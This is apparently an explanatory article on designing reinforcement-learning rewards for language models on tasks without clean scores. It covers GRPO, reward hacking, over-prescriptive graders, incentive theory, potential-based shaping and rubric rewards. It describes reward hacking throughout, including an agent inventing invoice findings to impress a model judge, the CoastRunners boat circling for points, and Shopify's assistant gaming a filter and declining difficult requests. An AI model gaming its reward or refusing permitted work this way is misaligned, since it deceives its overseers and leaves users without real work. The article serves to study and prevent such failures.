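# Reward Design for Hard-to-Quantify Tasks: Deterring Reward Hacking Without Over-Prescribing the Steps

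## Rewarding work that has no clean score

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, receives a number, called the reward, that represents how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Reward design means deciding what earns that reward. This is easy for a board game, because the rules determine who won. But companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now use reinforcement learning for memos, medical advice, research and software, where two competent people can disagree about which of two attempts is better. The designer wants a reward that is hard to earn by cheating but leaves the model free to do the work in whatever way turns out best, and these two aims compete.

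### One training step

The model in training is the *policy*, a rule for choosing what to write or do next. Barber and Denain described the usual set-up in early 2026 in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. The policy receives a written task and an *environment*, meaning the tools, files and simulated systems in which it can act. One complete attempt at the task is a *rollout*. A *grader* then scores the rollout. The grader may be software tests, an answer key, a person or another language model (a *model judge*). Finally, the training software updates the policy to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable. *Environment builders* are the people who make tasks, environments and graders, whether at a supplier or inside an AI laboratory.

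What counts as a high score? An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, answers by training a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the second model. It runs the policy several times on the same task and compares the rollouts with one another. Each rollout gets an *advantage*:

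advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread around their mean. A positive advantage raises the probability of everything the policy wrote and did in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. Training limits these changes by capping how much credit an update can gain from shifting any one probability and by penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model.

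Suppose the policy attempts a maths problem four times, and an answer key gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

| Scores of the four rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
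| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

(Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by three instead of four, which turns the first row into +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the update, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. It also gives the usual guard against dividing by zero, a small constant added to the standard deviation.)

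The last row matters most for anyone designing a reward. When all four scores are equal, whether the answers are all perfect or all failures, every advantage is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the update. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to assess image quality, 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%) had identical scores. *DAPO* (2025) proposes discarding tasks that every rollout passes or every rollout fails, and sampling more until the batch holds only mixed groups. The *MR-IQA-2* researchers tried this and got slightly better results, but it needed 1.866 times as many rollouts and about 40% more training time, and they went back to plain GRPO.

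Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on tasks where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With pass/fail scores, according to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), the advantage of a successful rollout equals the square root of failures over successes. One success among sixteen rollouts therefore gets an advantage of 3.87, against 1 when half of them succeed. If that lone success came from fooling the grader, training pushes the policy most strongly towards that trick. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. But all these methods take the grader's scores as given, so none of them can detect a bad score.

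### From answer keys to judgement

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a well-known demonstration of this loop, trained a model on mathematics, programming and logic tasks with very clean scores. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. It did not score the reasoning itself, because the researchers hypothesized that reasoning patterns defined by people might limit what the model could discover. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

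Apart from the tags, this was an *outcome reward*, which is given only for the finished result. It suits mathematics because a program can compare a final answer with a key using very little compute, and because all valid solutions reach the same answer. Software tests are similar, though many programs can pass the same tests and some are better engineered.

A *hard-to-quantify task* is one whose quality people can judge but no easy, exact check can measure. The AI company Anthropic contrasts coding with research in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, its January 2026 guide to testing agents (models that act through tools over many steps). Unit tests give a coding agent a plain pass or fail, whereas the standard for a research report depends on its purpose. A market scan and a scientific report call for different kinds of thoroughness, and experts may disagree about whether either is complete.

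DeepSeek's researchers wrote that dependable graders are difficult to build for tasks such as writing, and that a policy may find shortcuts when a model assigns the score. They used no learned graders for reasoning tasks. In the later stage that covered general requests, they used rewards from a model of human preferences only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to cheating. In January 2025 they called the wider problem an open challenge. Training on office work such as expense reports, spreadsheets and slides has still grown strongly, according to Barber and Denain.

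### Twenty invoices and a memo

For example, an agent might be given access to a folder of 20 invoices and asked to write a memo advising a finance director which ones to dispute. The director wants to know where the company has a case, how strong it is, and whether the money is worth disputing.

A designer could reward three things here: the totals, the advice and the steps taken. The totals can be checked against the correct sum for each invoice. The advice needs judgement, since a small overcharge by a supplier the company depends on may be better left alone. Because the environment keeps a log, the designer could also reward steps such as "opened every invoice". A reward for a step on the way to the result is called an *intermediate reward*.

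Rewarding steps is attractive because GRPO, when given an outcome reward, assigns the same advantage to every word and action in a rollout. A memo with nineteen sound judgements and one blunder gets a single number that doesn't identify the blunder. Step rewards can give a more local signal if the designer has picked the right steps.

Whatever the designer chooses, the training score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the quality the director cares about. It can mismeasure that quality in two ways.

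### When the grader is too loose

Suppose a model judge reads only the memo and scores it for insight and clarity. One rollout reports that a haulage firm billed for 14 hours of waiting time that the contract excludes, but no invoice mentions waiting time. Without the invoices, the judge cannot tell that the finding is invented, and the finding makes the memo look more thorough than an honest one that recommends two modest disputes. The memo scores above the group mean, so the update makes invented findings more likely. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended work well.

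*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the classic case, an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players understand the aim as finishing fast, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent settled in an isolated lagoon, where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, without having to finish the course.

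In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) interpret the target points as an intermediate reward that was meant to help the agent reach the finish but made circling more profitable than racing. Some intermediate rewards provably cannot have this effect. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that the problem grows with the power of the training method, because a strong learner will find the lagoon that a weak one may never find.

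*Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a developer's blog post, relays several newer examples from Shopify's training of Sidekick, its language-model assistant for merchants. When asked to find customers whose account status was "enabled", the model learned to search for customer tags containing that word instead of correctly filtering by the account-status field. It sometimes responded to difficult requests by explaining why it could not help instead of attempting them.

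### When the grader is too tight

Now suppose the designer has seen enough invented findings and decides to reward diligence. The agent earns points for opening the files in order from 1 to 20, for noting each total before moving on, and for writing the memo only after the last file. In one rollout, the agent instead extracts all twenty invoices into a single table, sorts them by supplier and immediately sees that two of them bill for the same delivery. This rollout produces the best memo of the group but gets the lowest score. A reward is *over-prescribed* when it favors a particular route or form and so marks down other good solutions.

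GRPO can turn a slight preference for the prescribed order into a strong push away from the better method. Suppose the four memos score 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58, and the last one uses the better method. The standard deviation is 0.014, so that rollout gets an advantage of −1.41, the same as it would get if the scores were 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3.

Strict graders can also reject correct answers. The developer's post describes a program that extracts facts from military press releases about Afghanistan. An exact-match check rejects the province name "Paktia" when the answer key has "Paktya", a rarer spelling of the same place that appears in 197 of 4,822 entries. The developer's fix is a list of accepted spellings, which works because someone noticed the variant in the data. For complex agent tasks, nobody can list every acceptable route in advance. In these cases, Mullen and Gunderman (2026),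 in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, advise developers to check whether the agent's steps solved the problem instead of enforcing a rigid sequence of tool calls. Their advice concerns testing, but grading errors also matter in training, where they change the model rather than just mislead a developer.

Rewarding form can be justified. DeepSeek's model tended to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning, so the researchers added a reward for the share of words in the target language. Performance fell slightly, but they accepted the loss because people could read the reasoning. A finance director may have equally good reasons to want a one-page memo with a table. The reward is over-prescribed when it rewards something the memo's reader has no use for.

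### Why one repair can cause the other fault

A grader often sees only signs of good work. Careful analysts, for example, tend to open every file, quote line items and set out their findings in a table. When a designer requires such a sign, the reward may penalise a good memo that used a better method without it, while still giving points to a bad memo that has it. An agent can open all twenty invoices and take in nothing from any of them.

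Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over. A fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one. These extra conditions rule out no result that anyone wants. For a memo, however, each added condition ("name at least three disputes", "cite a contract clause for each") blocks one kind of bluff but also rules out some honest memo, perhaps the one that recommends disputing nothing. If the designer then removes the conditions and asks a judge for an overall impression, bluffs like the haulage firm's imaginary waiting time can succeed again.

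The conflict is weaker for some checks than for others. Checking that every charge named in the memo appears on the invoice it cites would catch the invented finding and still let the agent open the files in any order. Checks on whether the result is true seem to restrict the agent less than checks on the steps it took, but they cover only part of what makes the advice good. For the rest, the designer needs judgement, often in the form of a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria usually written for one task.

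A designer also can't always tell which of the two faults has occurred. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking test. The model failed the test as written, yet Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer, though an airline might well call it a hack. Krakovna and colleagues place such cases on a spectrum that runs from the flipped block to AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the Go program's second game against Lee Sedol. They concede that nobody has an objective way to tell the two ends apart.

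There are four kinds of evidence on how to choose a reward. Theorists have proved results about incomplete measures and intermediate rewards, which are guaranteed only when their assumptions hold. Some researchers have trained models on rival rewards and compared the results, and others have audited graders for accepting wrong work or rejecting correct work. Environment builders have also described what goes wrong in practice, though most business in their market is private.

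## What theory says about partial measures and intermediate rewards

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Much of the theory of partial measures comes from economics, where the agent is an employee or a contractor. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of some of the output. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test, and preferred a fixed wage. Some teachers may also cheat, as one in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

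In the model, an agent divides effort among several tasks. The employer values all of them but can measure only some, and pays a base wage plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. The agent then chooses whatever division of effort gives the most pay for the least personal cost. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. If the agent doesn't mind risk, or the measure has no random error, the best pay rate for the first task is

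pay rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂, which comes from the agent's costs, is how much unmeasured effort the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort.

Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 2. If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best pay rate is 1 − 2 × 0.5, or zero. The measured work is still valuable, but the employer loses as much from the displaced work as it gains. If each extra unit displaces three quarters of a unit, the best rate is −0.5. Doing one task sometimes makes the other easier, which makes the ratio negative. With a ratio of −0.5, the best rate is 2, twice what the measured work is worth by itself. For the invoice memo, this suggests that a designer should ask how rewarding each feature affects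 the rest of the work. An agent that has to quote charges correctly must read the invoices, which probably improves its advice. Writing extra pages is more likely to take effort away from the advice.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a home contractor. The customer can measure whether the job finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail. They assume that the contractor can move effort freely between the two and is willing to do some work without a bonus, and that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. If the customer offers any bonus for finishing on time, the contractor puts all his effort into speed and the customer gets nothing of value. Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't care how he divides his effort, so he follows the customer's instructions. The fixed wage is therefore better, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

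### Ten units of effort

The same thing can happen to the memo. Suppose the agent has ten units of effort. Writing a page takes one unit, and the agent spends the rest on checking charges against the contracts. The finance director needs only two pages, so let the memo's value be the units of checking multiplied by the number of pages, counting at most two. The grader can't see the checking and gives one point per page.

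| Pages | Units of checking | Grader's score | Value to the director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A ten-page memo with nothing checked gets the highest score. But going from one page to two improves both the score and the memo, so a designer who looked only at the start of training would conclude that the reward works.

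Now suppose the designer finds a way to measure checking and adds 0.5 to the score for each unit. The agent still writes ten pages, because they score 10 while the best memo scores 2 + 4 = 6. If the rate is 1.5, the agent scores highest by checking for all ten units and writing nothing. When effort moves freely between tasks, as Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, an agent will do both only if an extra unit of effort earns the same reward on either one. A cap on rewarded pages works better here. If only the first two pages count and checking still earns 0.5 per unit, the best memo also gets the highest score. But the designer has to know that two pages is the right length, and it may not be for another set of invoices.

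The advice to use weak incentives carries over only partly to language models. A contractor on a fixed wage still does some work, but a policy that gets the same score for every rollout learns nothing from the scores. It can still act on habits from earlier training, and may follow an instruction to write two careful pages until the reward trains it to do otherwise. So the nearest equivalent of a weak incentive is less training against the doubtful score, or a heavier penalty for drifting from the reference model. DeepSeek's use of its preference-model reward for only 400 steps fits the first approach. Multiplying every score by 0.1 would not weaken the incentive under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores and so cancels the change.

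Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss two other methods. An employer who can't measure performance well can restrict the activities that compete with it, as when a firm forbids salespeople to sell other companies' products. A page limit on the memo would be a similar restriction and would need no scoring. The employer can also split the job, giving one worker the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another worker the rest. A designer could likewise reward the extraction of invoice totals in one set of training tasks and treat the advice separately, but the separation would be weaker than in a firm because both sets of tasks update the same model.

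### When the optimization continues

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider an AI agent that improves its proxy reward indefinitely. A person values L attributes of the world, but the proxy covers only J < L of them. The person always prefers more of every attribute. Resources are limited, so once the agent has used them fully, more of one attribute means less of another.

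Under these assumptions, if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. This happens because, as long as a missing attribute still uses some resources, the agent can get a little more proxy reward by moving them elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the conditions under which endless optimization drives the person's overall welfare arbitrarily low. The result applies to any rubric or other list of criteria that leaves something out.

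This argument depends heavily on scarcity. Early in training, a policy usually has weaknesses that hurt every attribute, so it can improve several at once. For example, an agent that learns to extract all twenty invoices into a table may write a longer and more accurate memo. The trade-off becomes severe only when the agent reaches some limit, such as the length of a rollout or its own ability. The theorem also describes the result of optimizing indefinitely, which real training runs don't do.

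Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two solutions. The first is a reward that refers to the whole state of the world, for example by penalizing changes to attributes that the designer didn't mention. The second is to let the person revise the proxy as the agent works. In the memo example, a designer could reward length until memos reach two pages, then reward something else. Revising the proxy requires someone to notice when a higher score no longer means higher quality, which is difficult if people look only at the score.

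### When a proxy cannot be hacked

An incomplete proxy may still be safe. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The length score fails this test because going from two pages to four raises the score from 2 to 4 but lowers the value from 16 to 12. It would pass if the agent could write only one or two pages.

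A grader can fail the test even when it ranks every single memo correctly. Suppose there are three possible memos:

| Memo | Grader's score | Value to the director |
|---|---|---|
| Invented findings | 0 | 0 |
| Safe summary | 9 | 1 |
| Excellent analysis | 10 | 10 |

One policy writes the excellent analysis half the time and invents findings the other half, so its average score and average value are both 5. A second policy always writes the safe summary, which has a score of 9 and a value of 1. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the score but loses most of the value. This can happen even though the grader ranked the three kinds of memo correctly, because it misjudged how much better one is than another. Language models choose their words partly at random, so training works on averages over several kinds of memo.

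Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the agent may use any policy, including randomized ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that give every policy the same expected reward and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof relies on expected reward being linear, meaning that mixing two policies mixes their expected rewards in the same proportion. If the designer allows only a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies can exist, as in the one-or-two-page example, but nobody can write out such a list for a large language model.

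The theorem establishes only that some change to the policy raises its score on a hackable proxy while doing harm, and training may never find that change. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about how training behaves, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A grader compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, and strong training then pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce. The hypothesis is plausible and fits the invented waiting-time charge from the haulage firm, but it has not been proved.

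### Bonuses that cancel out

Intermediate rewards raise a different problem, because adding one can lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour even when the final reward is exactly right. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they added a bonus for progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly, because riding away from the goal reduced its reward by less than riding towards the goal increased it.

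Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that doesn't have this fault. The designer first gives every state a progress score Φ, called the *potential*. A state is the whole situation at one moment, such as which invoices the agent has opened and what it has written. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

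The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ. When γ = 1, the bonus is the change in the progress score. Adding this kind of bonus to the reward is called *potential-based shaping*.

Consider a rollout of three steps, through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

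The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). This is called a telescoping sum, and everything between the first and last states cancels however long the rollout is. If the potential of the last state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence because it doesn't choose where it starts. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

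A version of the converse also holds. If a designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what the original reward is, no other bonus of this kind is sure to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the reward, according to the theorem as restated by Bahrpeyma (2026) in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A designer who knows more about the environment can safely make other changes, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of safe changes for each task.

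### Twenty invoices again

If an accepted memo earns 1.0 and the designer adds 0.1 each time the agent opens a file, the agent can earn 2.0 by opening the same invoice twenty times and writing nothing. The bicycle agent collected reward in the same way by riding in a loop.

The potential could instead be 0.1 times the number of *different* invoices opened so far, with γ = 1. The agent then earns 0.1 for opening a new invoice and nothing for reopening one, because only a new invoice raises the potential. At the end of the rollout the potential drops to zero, so the agent loses whatever it has earned this way. The table shows the total reward under each scheme, including the 1.0 for an accepted memo.

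| Rollout | 0.1 per opening | Potential, kept at the end | Potential, zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invoice opened 20 times, no memo | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All 20 opened once, no memo | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 12 opened once, accepted memo | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| All 20 opened once, accepted memo | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The middle column shows why the final potential has to be zero. Counting different invoices stops the agent from collecting twice for the same file, but an agent that opens all twenty and then gives up still earns 2.0. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that each step takes back the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to take back what it added. The final potential therefore has to be zero however a rollout ends, including when the agent runs out of time.

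The scheme in the last column also avoids over-prescription, because it rewards diligence along the way without requiring it. An agent that needs to open only twelve files, perhaps because a script extracts the other eight, gets the same total as one that opens every file. But the theorem applies whether the original reward favors good behavior or bad. If the grader accepts a memo with an invented finding, potential-based shaping preserves the incentive for that hack too.

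*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately allows a nonzero final potential. The paper observes that when only reaching the goal earns a reward, a zero final potential gives the same total to every rollout that misses the goal, however close it came. Allowing other values gives up the guarantee that comes with a zero final potential, in exchange for a stronger effect on learning speed.

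Researchers can also lose the guarantee unintentionally. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics with GRPO and a bonus for solutions that differed from others in the group. They defined the potential as the diversity of the text so far and claimed that the best policy would not change. But in their formula the finished answer keeps its potential, so the bonuses add up to the diversity of the final answer, discounted for its length. That total varies between rollouts, and the policy can raise it.

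When all answers received this bonus, they became far longer and test accuracy fell badly. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Results were good when only correct answers received the bonus, and the best version averaged 43.1 on six mathematics tests, against 40.7 for a GRPO baseline. A bonus given only if the final result is also accepted is called a *gated reward*. Wrong answers get nothing for being unusual, but some correct answers still receive more reward than others, so the theorem doesn't cover this method.

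### Why GRPO cancels the bonus

For a language model, the state is usually the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action adds one token (a word or piece of a word). Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that researchers commonly set γ to 1 and give a reward only at the end.

All the rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same prompt, so they have the same starting potential, Φ(s₀). If the potential ends at zero, the bonuses add −Φ(s₀) to every rollout's total. Take four rollouts with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and a starting potential of 0.3. The totals become 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3. Their mean also falls by 0.3 and their spread doesn't change, so the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58, and the step-by-step progress bonuses have no effect on the update.

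Plain GRPO scores each rollout by its total reward and ignores when each reward arrives. Potential-based shaping therefore has no effect if the final potential is zero, and loses its guarantee if it isn't. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives GRPO by assuming a single reward at the end and γ = 1. Shaping bonuses can help only if the training method gives different credit to different steps. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) likewise attributes the advantage of potential-based shaping to its help with credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to a result.

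An ideal potential would be a forecast of the final score. Suppose the forecast for a memo starts at 0.3. The agent finds two invoices for the same delivery and the forecast rises to 0.6, so that step earns +0.3. The agent then adds the invented waiting-time charge and the forecast falls to 0.1, so that step earns −0.5. The memo fails and the potential drops to zero, which adds another −0.1. The bonuses sum to −0.3, as the theorem requires, but the step that added the invented charge now receives its own penalty. Because the forecast has to predict the grader's score, even a perfect forecast will rise when the agent invents a charge if the grader rewards invented charges.

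Giving credit by step doesn't guarantee a benefit either. *TAPO* (2026) describes a method called GiGPO, which finds moments in different rollouts where the agents saw the same thing, compares what they did next, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage. If the comparison counts all later rewards and the potential depends only on what the agents saw, the bonuses cancel again, because each agent's remaining bonuses sum to the same number, the negative of the potential at that moment. The bonuses make a difference when the method counts rewards only a few steps ahead or uses a learned forecast that is still inaccurate.

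The theorem applies to learners that add up all the rewards that follow an action. In the invoice example, an agent that has opened all twenty files and submits an accepted memo gets 1.0 for the memo but loses 2.0 of potential, so the submission scores −1.0, while opening each file scored +0.1. A training method that judged every action by its immediate reward alone would teach the agent never to submit.

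*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a failure of this general type. Wang trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and added a small bonus whenever the agent's prediction of what it would see next became more accurate. The bonuses telescoped, so they could change a rollout's total by at most 0.1, while success was worth 10. But the software compared individual steps across a group of four rollouts and divided the differences by the steps' standard deviation. When all four rollouts failed, the bonus supplied much of the remaining variation, and the division enlarged it to the size of a normal training signal.

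All eleven runs that kept this bonus and the usual division throughout collapsed, across several environments and model sizes. By the end, the ALFWorld agents predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Cutting the bonus to a tenth didn't help, and final success rates were 0% or 1% at all three sizes tested. When Wang removed the division, performance returned to about the level of training without the bonus. As Wang acknowledges, the theorem didn't apply, because the potential depended on the policy's own predictions. The experiment still shows that a bonus with a tiny total can dominate training, so a designer can't judge a bonus's safety by its size alone.

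### Finding a potential for a memo

Bahrpeyma separates two questions about shaping: whether the best policy under the new reward is still best under the old one, and whether the new reward is easier to learn from. Theorists have answered the first question for several kinds of bonus. They have only limited results on the second, and these depend on the particular construction.

For the memo, the second question is how to find a good Φ. The share of invoices opened is easy to count but is a poor measure of the advice. A model judge could rate the draft after every step, but the designer would then need a grader for half-finished memos as well as finished ones, and half-finished work can be harder to judge. An agent that deletes a weak draft to start again may be doing the right thing, yet the draft's rating would fall at once. The loss cancels over the whole rollout, but a training method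 that gives credit by step may still discourage the deletion for a long time before further training corrects this. Trained step graders face the same difficulty.

Inconsistent ratings from a judge cause a further problem. Suppose the judge rates a draft at 0.4 when the agent finishes a paragraph, then rates the same draft at 0.3 when calculating the next bonus. The first bonus adds 0.4 but the next subtracts only 0.3, so the agent gains 0.1 without improving the draft. The theory still holds for a potential that changes over time, provided that the value subtracted for each state equals the value added for it. The designer should therefore store the first rating and reuse it.

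None of these results can be used to predict how soon a policy will find a flaw in its reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor picks the most profitable plan immediately, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent optimizes for as long as it takes. GRPO, however, can reinforce only behavior that appears in its rollouts. If a policy exploits a flaw in one of every thousand rollouts, a group of sixteen has a 1.6% chance of containing an example, and a run of 1,000 groups will contain about sixteen. If the rate is one in a million, the whole run has about a 1.6% chance of containing one. A designer who knew the rate could calculate these odds in advance, but the rate depends on the model, the task and the grader, and it changes during training.

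## Training with rubrics and model judges

### Scores learned from comparisons

The theory above starts from a numerical reward, but to score the advice in a memo, the designer first has to turn somebody's judgement into a number.

The older method learns the number from comparisons. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A developer then trains a *reward model*, usually a language model that outputs a single score instead of text, to score the chosen answers higher. If a and b are the scores of answers A and B, the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

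probability that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

A memo with a score of 2 should therefore beat one with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made, and reinforcement learning then uses the model's scores as rewards. According to *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), such reward models are still the standard source of reward in training from human feedback.

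With a reward model, the designer doesn't have to explain what makes a memo good, but the model may learn the wrong criteria. Suppose finance staff prefer memo A because it spotted a duplicate delivery. If A is also longer and contains a table, the reward model may learn to favor length and tables. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists answer length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the superficial features that these models tend to overfit to. Errors are also hard to trace because a single score doesn't show which quality determined it.

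The alternative is to write the criteria down. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, explains that this became practical by about 2023, when models such as GPT-4 could apply written criteria well enough to serve as judges.

### From a reference answer to a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used rubrics directly as training rewards. Their rubrics apply to the finished answer, but other researchers have written rubrics for individual steps.

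Each rubric starts from a question that already has a reference answer. A language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) read both and wrote a list of criteria. The model was told to write 7 to 20, and the finished rubrics average 7.5. Each criterion has to make sense by itself, so that a judge can check it without outside knowledge, and each belongs to one of four categories. *Essential* criteria cover facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid, *important* ones cover key reasoning and completeness, *optional* ones cover style or extra depth, and *pitfall* criteria describe common mistakes.

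One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, then recommends about 150 as a safer start. One essential criterion requires the recommendation of 150, but another requires the formula that led to 780, and an important criterion requires the step-by-step calculation. An answer that recommended the right dose for good reasons without using that formula would fail the last two criteria. The rubric is over-prescriptive because it requires the reference answer's method as well as its conclusion.

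### Turning verdicts into a reward

A model judge then checks each criterion and answers yes or no. In the simplest version, the reward is

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is therefore the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. With these weights, the bicarbonate answer that skipped the formula would score 0.68 even if it met every other criterion.

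A rubric for the invoice memo might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Identifies the two invoices that bill for the same delivery | 5 |
| Explains how strong the company's case is in each dispute | 3 |
| Ranks the disputes by the money at stake | 2 |
| Pitfall: reports a charge that appears on no invoice | −4 |

Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, so that an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. The judge would check whether the memo reports only real charges and, if it does, award 4 points. The total available weight is then 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14. A memo that meets the first two criteria and avoids the pitfall scores 12/14, or 0.86. One that meets all three criteria but invents a charge scores 10/14, or 0.71.

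The honest memo wins, as it should. But GRPO compares each memo with its whole group, and the other memos may be weaker:

| Memo | Weight earned | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate found, cases assessed, nothing invented | 5 + 3 + 4 | 12/14 | +1.39 |
| All three criteria met, one charge invented | 5 + 3 + 2 | 10/14 | +0.28 |
| Duplicate found, nothing invented | 5 + 4 | 9/14 | −0.28 |
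| Cases assessed, nothing invented | 3 + 4 | 7/14 | −1.39 |

The memo with the invented charge scores above average, so training makes everything in it more likely, including the invention. In a weighted sum, enough good points can outweigh a fault. For every memo without an invented charge to score higher than every memo with one, the pitfall must weigh more than the other three criteria combined, which here means more than 10.

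The designer could instead subtract 4 for an invented charge and divide by 10. The two memos would score 0.8 and 0.6, but their advantages under GRPO would not change. When a whole group shares a rubric, dividing by the total weight therefore matters only in variants such as Dr. GRPO, or when the designer adds the rubric score to another reward.

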